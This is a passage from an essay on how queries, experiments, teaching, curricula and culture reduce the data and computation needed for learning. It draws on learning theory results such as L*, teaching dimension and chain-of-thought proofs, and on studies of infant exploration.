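But there is a limit to how much good questions can reduce the data a learner needs. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, so picking out one rule among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ takes at least 1,000 queries. About 70,000 random examples are enough to find a rule that is 99 per cent accurate, so the best possible questions would reduce the number by a factor of about 70. Children seem to hear enough sentences to learn grammar even without queries, so if queries determine whether they succeed, it is probably by reducing the computation required.

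### Queries that save computation

Noisy parity shows how large that reduction can be. When the strings have 1,000 bits and one label in ten is wrong, nobody knows a feasible way to find the secret subset from random examples. But a learner who can choose the strings can run an ordinary controlled experiment by asking for the label of any string, changing one bit and asking again. Without noise, the label changes exactly when that position is in the subset. With noise, the comparison is right 82 per cent of the time, so the learner repeats it with 45 different strings and takes the majority result. Doing this for every position takes 90,000 queries and very little calculation, and it finds the whole subset with more than 99 per cent probability.

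Finite automata, machines that move between a fixed number of states, are another example. Dana Angluin's *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (1987) presents L*, an algorithm that learns them using two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner picks an input and finds out how the automaton responds. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete automaton and either is told that the automaton is correct or receives a counterexample.

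Take a toy lamp with one button. The lamp is on after two presses, five presses, eight presses and so on, and is otherwise off. The learner finds that the lamp is off at the start and off after one press, so it proposes a lamp that never lights. The counterexample is two presses. From this the learner works out that "no presses" and "one press" must be different states, even though the lamp is off in both, because one more press has different effects. It now uses that extra press as a test:

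| Presses so far | Lamp now | Lamp after one more press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off | Off |
| 1 | Off | On |
| 2 | On | Off |
| 3 | Off | Off |

The last row matches the first, so the learner proposes a cycle of three states, which is correct.

The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* prove that the number of queries grows only polynomially. For an automaton with 100 states and two buttons, and counterexamples of at most 100 presses, the bound is about 31,000 membership queries and 100 proposals, although such an automaton's transition table can be filled in 10⁴⁰⁰ ways. The learner doesn't need a teacher who knows the whole automaton, since it can check each proposal against random examples and treat any mismatch as a counterexample. But it must restart the automaton before each query, which children often can't do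 with the real world.

Without membership queries, the same problem is probably infeasible. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant prove that an efficient method for learning automata from random examples, even one that does only slightly better than guessing, could be used to break RSA, a widely used encryption system.

Their argument treats an eavesdropper as a learner. In a system like RSA, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt one quickly. The eavesdropper can encrypt as many messages as she likes, so she has a supply of encrypted messages whose decryptions she already knows. If she could learn the decryption rule from these examples, she could read everyone else's messages. The rule is short and runs fast for anyone who has the key, so the only difficulty is finding it.

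L* gets around this by asking about inputs that random examples never include. Angluin and Kharitonov, in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, point out that the hard examples for automata consist of one string written out many times. A small automaton can't check that all the copies match, so it can't reject every string in which they differ. L* can ask about those strings too. Children do something similar when they try things that adults rarely do, such as posting a sandwich through a letterbox.

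### Experiments on causes

Choosing what to do also helps a learner tell causes from effects. If a light and a hum always occur together, watching them may not reveal which one causes the other, but switching the light on and off might. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) calculates how many experiments a learner needs to find all the causal relations among N variables, when in each experiment the learner sets some variables at random and observes the rest.

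An efficient plan is to number the variables in binary. In the first experiment, the learner randomises every variable whose number has a 1 in the first place, then does the same for the second place, and so on. Any two numbers differ in at least one place, so for every pair there is an experiment that randomises only one of the two. If the pair is directly connected, that experiment shows the direction of the connection. One further round of observation, with nothing randomised, shows which pairs are connected. The total is log₂ N + 1, but it rises quickly if the learner can't control many variables at once. For 1,024 variables:

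| Most variables randomised at once | Experiments needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 767 |
| 16 | 191 |
| 256 | 19 |
| No limit | 11 |

An infant with two hands is near the top of this table. The calculation also assumes there are no hidden causes, feedback loops or biases in which cases the learner sees, and it doesn't include the repeated trials each experiment would need.

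### Where queries do not help

Angluin and Kharitonov prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, learners can't feasibly learn logical formulas, nondeterministic automata or context-free grammars, which build phrases within phrases, even with membership queries, which let them ask whether any example fits the rule they are trying to learn. So even a child who could ask whether any sentence is grammatical couldn't feasibly learn every context-free grammar. The proof uses encryption systems that are secure even against an attacker who can have any message decrypted except the one she wants to read, because such an attacker has the same power as a learner with membership queries.

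Angluin and Kharitonov also credit Valiant with an earlier proof that some logical circuits remain unpredictable even when the learner can make queries, if there are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Letting the engineer in AI-by-Learning ask people questions would therefore not make the worst cases feasible if the permitted programs include such circuits. So exploration alone can't explain children's success, and what they explore must also be easier than the worst case.

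Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, note that queries often speed up learning, particularly when the learner faces only a specific distribution. This is encouraging for children, who have to deal only with the human world. But queries can fail to reduce the number of examples needed, even in a very simple setting. Suppose that only ten neighbouring stones in the row of a million ring the bell. They could be any of 100,000 separate blocks of ten, and each silent stone rules out only one of these, so in the worst case the learner needs almost 100,000 tests to find the right block. Random testing would take a similar number. Once the learner has found one ringing stone, by luck or because someone pointed it out, it takes about 40 more tests to find both ends of the block.

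Unreliable answers cause a different problem. If each answer is wrong with the same probability, a learner can repeat or adjust its tests and keep most of its advantage. But *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning* describes another case, perhaps the most common in practice, in which answers can be arbitrarily close to coin tosses. If answers become less reliable closer to the boundary between categories, an efficient learner soon has to ask the questions with the least reliable answers. Many everyday categories are like this. People agree about which things are clearly cups or bowls, but a child who asks about something in between may get a different answer from each parent.

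### How well adults choose their questions

*Human Active Learning* (Castro, Kalish and colleagues, 2008) compared people with the theory on a version of the threshold problem. In the experiment, 33 university students saw computer images of "alien eggs" that varied smoothly from spiky to round. Spiky eggs usually hatched into snakes and round ones into birds, and the students had to find the shape at which the usual result changed from snake to bird. Fourteen students chose which eggs to hatch, 13 saw random eggs, and six saw eggs chosen by an algorithm. Each student hatched 45 eggs in each of five sessions, with a different rate of misleading results in each session.

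When misleading results were rare, the students who chose their own eggs did better than those who saw random ones, and their error fell exponentially. It fell much more slowly than it could have. Converting the fitted rates into the number of eggs it took to halve the error gives:

| Misleading results | Students choosing eggs | Theoretical guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 2 |
| 5% | 17 | 4 |
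| 10% | 19 | 6 |
| 20% | 23 | 13 |
| 40% | 139 | 139 |

The match in the last row isn't impressive, because at that noise level the students who chose their eggs did no better than those who didn't. The comparison in the first row may be unfair to the students, who could barely tell apart two shapes that differed by 6 per cent of the range. Perfect halving gets the error down to about 3 per cent after four eggs, so nobody could improve much with the other 41.

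Castro and colleagues point out that poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments about categories are weaker if learners can seek out the information they lack. This is easier with the eggs in the study than with grammar, because a listener who understands an ungrammatical sentence may answer it without indicating that it was wrong.

### What infants look at

Infants can't follow instructions, but they look away when they lose interest. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) used this to test which events hold infants' attention. They showed 42 infants, aged seven and eight months, animated boxes that opened repeatedly. How often a toy was inside varied from box to box. A statistical model calculated how probable each event was, given the earlier ones.

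The infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising. They preferred events with about 1.25 bits of surprise, to which the model had given a probability of about 42 per cent. The effect was small. The chance of looking away rose by 5 per cent for each unit of squared distance from the average surprise, measured in standard deviations. In a second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes at a time, the chance rose by 31 per cent, or by 43 per cent when the model also accounted for the previous toy.

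Other research partly supports this pattern. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* cites studies in which infants and children were least likely to turn away from information of medium complexity. *Edge structure influences infants' and toddlers' engagement with natural scenes* reports that the number of edges in a photograph of a natural scene, a rough measure of visual complexity, affected how long older infants looked at it, but not how long younger infants or toddlers did.

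A preference for moderate surprise isn't the same as choosing good queries. The best test in the threshold problem has two equally likely results and provides one bit of information. A fair coin also provides one bit per toss, but an infant could watch any number of tosses without getting better at predicting the next one. Some roboticists avoid this problem by programming robots to practise whatever is currently improving their predictions most. Kidd and colleagues leave open whether the infants' preference helps them learn.

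### What infants handle and ask about

Handling an object can be a more specific test than looking at it. In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) showed 110 infants aged 11 months either an event that seemed impossible, such as an object passing through a wall, or a nearly identical ordinary one. Infants who saw the seemingly impossible event learned more effectively about the object, explored it more, and explored it in ways that suited what they had seen. According to Smithsonian Magazine, they banged a toy car that had seemed to go through a wall, and picked up and dropped one that had seemed to roll over a gap without falling.

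This roughly resembles L*. The impossible event is like a counterexample to what the infant expected, and banging the car is like a query about whether it is solid. But the learning test was about a new property of the object, so it doesn't measure how much the infants found out by banging or dropping it.

Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe a study by another group, Sim and Xu, in which 13-month-olds watched an experimenter seem to draw balls at random from two boxes, each holding many colours. The infants spent more time reaching into the box that had produced balls of only one colour. In 2025 Cao, Smith-Flores and colleagues, including Feigenson, reported that violations of social expectations also improve infants' learning, in a paper listed on the Lab for Child Development's *Surprise-Induced Learning* page. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*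 notes that developmental psychologists disagree about whether infants look longer at such events because of the events' appearance alone. The banging and dropping are harder to explain by appearance alone.

Infants can also ask other people for information by pointing. In *Infants Learn What They Want to Learn*, Begus, Gliga and Southgate (2014) offered 16-month-olds pairs of unfamiliar objects and waited for them to point at one. An experimenter then demonstrated the function of either that object or the other one. Ten minutes later, the infants reproduced the function significantly more often if it belonged to the object they had pointed at, although they had watched both kinds of demonstration equally closely.

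Pointing seems to be partly a request for information. *Who Leads and Who Follows?* cites studies in which 12-month-olds pointed more when an adult responded with something new about the object, and 16-month-olds pointed more for an adult who could name objects correctly than for one who couldn't. But in the study by Begus and colleagues, both objects in each pair were new to the infants, so pointing at one didn't obviously get them a more informative demonstration. They apparently learned more from a demonstration they wanted. This effect could make each example somewhat more valuable without changing how the number of examples needed grows with the difficulty of the task.

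### An experiment that could show the advantage

None of these experiments shows infants gaining an exponential advantage from exploring. They measure what infants attend to and remember, but not how quickly their errors decrease with each query. It is therefore unclear how much children depend on well-chosen queries, and whether exploration does more than keep them interested.

An infant version of the egg experiment could help decide this. Infants might be shown a row of toys arranged by size, in which every toy above a certain size makes a sound when pressed. For rows of 3, 7 and 15 toys, the halving method finds the boundary in 2, 3 and 4 presses, while trying the toys in order can take 3, 7 and 15. The important measurement is how the number of presses grows with the length of the row. If infants needed about one more press each time the row doubled in length, they would be getting the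 exponential gain.

Some infants would choose which toys to press, and others would see random toys. A third group would see the toys that an infant in the first group had chosen. If the third group did as well as the first, the benefit would come from the information in the examples. If it did worse, the act of choosing would matter too, perhaps because infants pay more attention to the results of their own actions. The researchers would also have to test toys on both sides of the boundary afterwards. In the egg experiment, nearly all the students who saw the algorithm's choices noticed that the eggs were closing in on the boundary and gave the latest one as their answer.

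## What teaching and inherited culture add to learning

A learner who doesn't know what to ask can still do well if someone who knows the answer picks the examples. In the row of a million stones, a teacher needs to show only two, the heaviest stone that doesn't ring the bell and the lightest one that does. These fix the threshold exactly, while a learner who picks its own tests needs about 20. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) gives the same figure of two examples for any threshold on a line.

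### The fewest examples that will do

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turn this idea into a measure. A teaching sequence for a rule is a list of labelled examples that fits this rule and no other in a class C. The teaching dimension of C is the number of examples that an ideal teacher needs for the hardest rule in the class:

td(C) = max over c in C of (length of the shortest teaching sequence for c).

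The examples must work for any learner that picks a rule consistent with them. This condition stops the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code, such as showing stone 17 to mean "rule 17".

Teachers help most when the learner doesn't know where to look. If only ten neighbouring stones ring the bell, a learner may need almost 100,000 tests to find them. A teacher can show the first and last stones that ring and the silent stones just outside them, and these four examples identify the block, however long it is. The same method works for a category that requires each of d features to lie within some range, where 2 + 2d examples are enough, or 22 for ten features.

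For other classes of rules, a teacher is almost useless. Suppose that either every stone rings the bell or exactly one of the million is silent. To teach that every stone rings, the teacher must show all of them, because any stone she leaves out might be the silent one. Yet a learner who guesses that they all ring will be wrong about at most one stone in a million. Teaching takes so many examples here only because Goldman and Kearns require the learner to identify the rule exactly, which everyday learning rarely demands. The problem is more serious for some classes of fairly short logical formulas, where even the best teacher needs exponentially many examples.

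The teacher may also struggle to find the best examples. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the shortest teaching sequence is NP-hard, although a simple method finds one whose length is within a logarithmic factor of the shortest.

Parity shows why counting examples isn't enough to measure what a teacher contributes. For noise-free parity on 1,000 bits, a theorem in the same paper guarantees a teaching sequence of at most 1,000 examples, barely fewer than the roughly 1,007 that suffice when examples are random. But the teacher can choose strings that contain a single 1, so that each label shows whether that position is in the secret subset and the learner has no equations to solve.

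### Easy examples first

A curriculum, meaning an ordering or selection of examples that makes later learning easier, can reduce computation in a similar way. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, trained neural networks to learn parities on 100 bits, mostly with five bits in the secret subset. About half the bits were 1 in most of the strings, but typical experiments also included a few sparse strings, averaging one 1 each.

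The sparse strings reveal which bits matter. If a relevant bit is 1 in a sparse string, the other four relevant bits are probably all 0, so the label is probably odd. With five relevant bits, the chances are:

| | Ordinary strings | Sparse strings |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an odd label when a relevant bit is 1 | 50% | 96% |
| Chance of an odd label when an irrelevant bit is 1 | 50% | 5% |

A network that trains on the sparse strings first can pick out the relevant bits one at a time, by how well each predicts the label. It then trains on all the strings to learn how those bits combine. If the network trains on the strings in random order, the few sparse ones have little influence on each update.

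Abbe and colleagues prove that, for parities of a fixed size, a two-layer network with this curriculum needs a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of bits, d. Without the curriculum, the same network needs on the order of d² steps or more if the parity involves at least six bits and sparse strings are rarer than about one in d⁴. Nobody has proved the second result for ordinary training, only for training with noise added to each update.

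In the experiments, the curriculum also reduced the number of examples needed. When 1 per cent of the strings were sparse, networks trained with it learned every parity tested from 100,000 examples. When sparse strings were very rare, networks trained without it needed about a million examples to learn the five-bit parity. The curriculum slowed training when half the strings were sparse, and it hardly helped with a target that combined a two-bit parity and a six-bit one.

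Reducing the number of steps from d² to d is useful but doesn't make an infeasible problem feasible. This curriculum also doesn't need a teacher who knows the rule. Abbe and colleagues selected the sparse strings by counting, which took less than a second for ten million strings. The engineer in AI-by-Learning could sort records the same way, and the 2024 theorem already allows for any such method. To give children an advantage that the theorem doesn't account for, a curriculum must contain examples that random records lack.

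Adding easier problems to the data can make a much larger difference. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reader who learns that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and must work out when John plays. The text doesn't mention that quarterbacks play football, so the reader must already know it. In the formal version, the learner has to follow k links given in each problem, alternating with k hidden links that it must discover.

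If the data contain only full k-step problems, any learner that relies on statistical queries needs a number of examples or a computing time that grows exponentially with k. This class of learners includes many common methods, and Wang and colleagues use it as a guide to what gradient descent can do. They prove that a transformer can learn the task with polynomial resources if the data also contain problems with 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k steps. Once the transformer can solve two-step problems, it can treat each pair of steps in a four-step problem as a single unit.

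The transformer succeeds even when the easy and hard problems are mixed together, so in this task the learner needs easy problems but doesn't need anyone to sort the problems by difficulty.

### Showing the working

A teacher can also break up a single hard problem by showing the intermediate steps. Suppose the secret subset contains eight of 1,000 bits. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ such subsets. But the parity of eight bits can be computed in seven steps. Four steps each combine two of the bits, two combine those results, and one combines the last two. If the teacher shows the result of every step, the learner only has to find which two earlier values each step uses. That means searching about 500,000 pairs seven times, or about 3.5 million pairs in all.

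In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) prove a result of this kind for networks. A broad family of gradient-based methods can't feasibly learn large parities from answers alone if the gradients contain small errors. But a simple transformer that also sees the correct intermediate results can learn any parity in one update. The limit is on these methods and not on the data, since Kim and Suzuki point out that Gaussian elimination needs only the answers.

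*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies the general case, in which a learner must discover a rule that it applies repeatedly to reach an answer. For a finite set of candidate rules, the paper's bound on the number of examples needed is the same whether or not the learner sees the steps. But if it is easy to find a rule that fits individual steps, learning from visible steps takes only polynomial time, while learning from answers alone may take longer than that. For some infinite sets of rules, seeing the steps also reduces the number of examples needed, from one that can grow in proportion to the number of steps T to one that grows no faster than log T.

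Writing out steps can also help a learner use what it has learned. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to combine a series of 8 to 128 operations, such as rearrangements of five objects. Networks that learned to write down the running result after each operation were right at every length. Those that gave only the final answer did no better than guessing on long series. *Ceiling of a Task* explains that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't perform a long chain of dependent steps in a single pass, however it was trained. Part of the advantage of writing out steps therefore comes from the extra computation it allows, not from help in finding the rule.

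### Examples that someone chose for the learner

People seem to teach from easy to hard. *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (Bengio, 2012) describes an experiment in which people who had to teach a concept to a robot began with easier examples and built up from there. Infants pay special attention to faces, emotional expressions and deliberate movements. *Cecelia Heyes's Cognitive Gadgets* (Gerrans, 2023) describes these tendencies as adaptations for learning from other people.

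A learner can learn more from an example by considering why someone chose it. Suppose a child hears "dax" applied to three Dalmatians, and one dog in 20 is a Dalmatian. She wonders whether the word means "Dalmatian" or "dog".

If the adult was naming the only animals in sight, the labels are equally true whether "dax" means Dalmatian or dog, so they don't help the child choose between the two. If the adult picked three daxes at random, all three would always be Dalmatians under the first meaning, but only once in 8,000 times under the second. An adult who wanted to teach that "dax" means dog would have included a poodle. The same three examples can therefore be uninformative or almost conclusive, depending on how the child thinks the adult chose them.

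In 2014, Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths published a theory of how people teach and learn by example. The students in the egg experiment made a cruder inference than the theory describes when they gave the algorithm's latest egg as their answer. This kind of inference goes wrong if nobody chose the examples with the learner in mind.

Children's success with language probably doesn't depend mainly on deliberate teaching. Tsimane' children learn their language even though adults seldom speak to them directly. Adults can still help without explaining anything, for instance by letting a child join in with the easier parts of a task. But if children can learn a language mostly by watching and overhearing, a theory that relies on well-chosen examples doesn't explain how.

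### How culture might guide a brain

Teaching may matter more for ideas that a child would be unlikely to discover alone. Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, proposes that the brain learns roughly as those networks do, through many small adjustments that each tend to improve its predictions. Such a learner can get stuck at a local optimum, where no small change helps even though a very different arrangement would work better. Bengio thinks this is especially likely with abstract concepts, which depend on many layers of processing.

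On his account, other people help the learner avoid these traps. When two people look at the same scene and one names something in it, the listener tries to predict the word from what she sees. This pushes her brain toward representing the concept behind the word, which it might never have found from the scene alone. The word guides a layer of processing between the raw input and the final decision, as an intermediate result does in a parity problem.

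Bengio's evidence comes from artificial networks. In one set of experiments, networks that started from different random weights each reached a different solution. Networks that were first trained one layer at a time reached better solutions that none of the others found.

However, networks that get stuck with one training method may succeed with another. *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning* (2018) revisits a task that required networks to analyse shapes in pictures. In the original study, general-purpose networks had an error rate of 50 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for a two-stage network given extra structural information. The researchers blamed local optima for the general-purpose networks' failure. The 2018 paper reports solving the task with newer training methods and no extra information. Human brains may likewise have better ways of learning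 than Bengio assumes, in which case they would need less guidance.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes goes further than Bengio in her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*, arguing that people inherit some of their ways of thinking through culture, as well as facts and skills. Gerrans explains that she uses reading as her model. Literate adults have specialised brain circuits for reading, but no genes specify those circuits. Children build them through general learning processes in a society that already reads, and the circuits would disappear if the society stopped reading.

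Heyes extends this account to imitation, language and understanding other people's minds. Many psychologists took newborns' copying of tongue movements as proof that imitation is innate, but Gerrans reports that the most comprehensive controlled study found no such copying. It is harder for her to explain why very young infants and chimpanzees look towards the place where someone last saw an object, even after it has moved, as if they understood that the person has a false belief. Heyes thinks they may only have associated the person with the place. Gerrans finds her case against an innate module for mind reading persuasive, but says that critics may consider such case-by-case explanations messy. He thinks the question about language is unsettled.

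If Heyes is right, children learn from their community some of the cognitive abilities that seem to be genetically inherited. Evolution then had to produce less and the genome has to store less, but a child's success is also weaker evidence of what one brain can learn from scratch.

### Who paid for the search

Someone had to discover everything that culture passes on, so a sceptic can object that culture only moves the work of learning to earlier generations. Rich and colleagues similarly argue that adding cultural evolution doesn't remove the worst-case limits.

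It is possible to estimate how large that earlier cost could have been. Suppose that 100 billion people have ever lived, and generously allow each of them the 10²⁴ operations that Carlsmith's central estimate implies for 32 years. Together they performed 10³⁵ operations, which one can set beside Cotra's estimate for animal evolution:

| | Animal evolution | Human culture |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 600 million years | about 300,000 years |
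| Individuals | 10²¹ alive at any time | 10¹¹ in total |
| Computation in nervous systems | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10³⁵ FLOP |

Human brains have performed about 10³⁵ operations over the whole of history. This is at most about a millionth of evolution's total, and most of it went into seeing, walking and other activities that discovered nothing. The evolutionary version of the existence argument can therefore include all of human history with almost no increase in the computation it assumes. The childhood version is more vulnerable, because a child who learns algebra at school uses one lifetime's computation, and the total for human history is 100 billion times as much.

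Culture could not have made its discoveries by blind guessing. If everyone who ever lived had tried a new idea every second for 32 years, they would have tried 10²⁰ ideas, only enough to test every string of 66 bits. Bengio notes that adding people speeds up such a search at best in proportion to their number. He expects much larger gains when people combine good ideas from different sources, because each generation can then improve the parts separately. The gain would be exponential if the parts were independent, but he accepts that ideas usually depend on one another.

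An engineer may not have to repeat this search, because people have left its results in textbooks, worked examples and conversations with children. A large enough sample of human behaviour would include some of these. The result by Wang and colleagues suggests that a mixture of easy and hard material can be enough, at least in their artificial task. But records can't include a teacher's response to the learner's own mistakes.

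### A child without a community

Bengio considers testing his theory by raising a primate without contact with other primates or guidance from people. He points out that loneliness alone might harm the animal's thinking, so it would need a human carer who gave it warmth but taught it nothing. Cases in which isolated children fail to acquire language are hard to interpret for the same reason, since these children have usually been neglected as well. Still, even a well-loved child can't learn English without being exposed to it.

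An isolated child's failure to learn language limits the existence argument but doesn't refute it. The argument applies to a child together with a community that already has a language, because only that combination is known to produce speakers reliably in feasible time. The argument still holds because the people in that community are also physical systems with finite resources.

That community must have come from people who had no language to pass on. If children who hear a degraded language improve it, as Bowers reports, a full language could have developed over many generations without any single child inventing one. The 10³⁵ operations already include the brain activity of all those generations.
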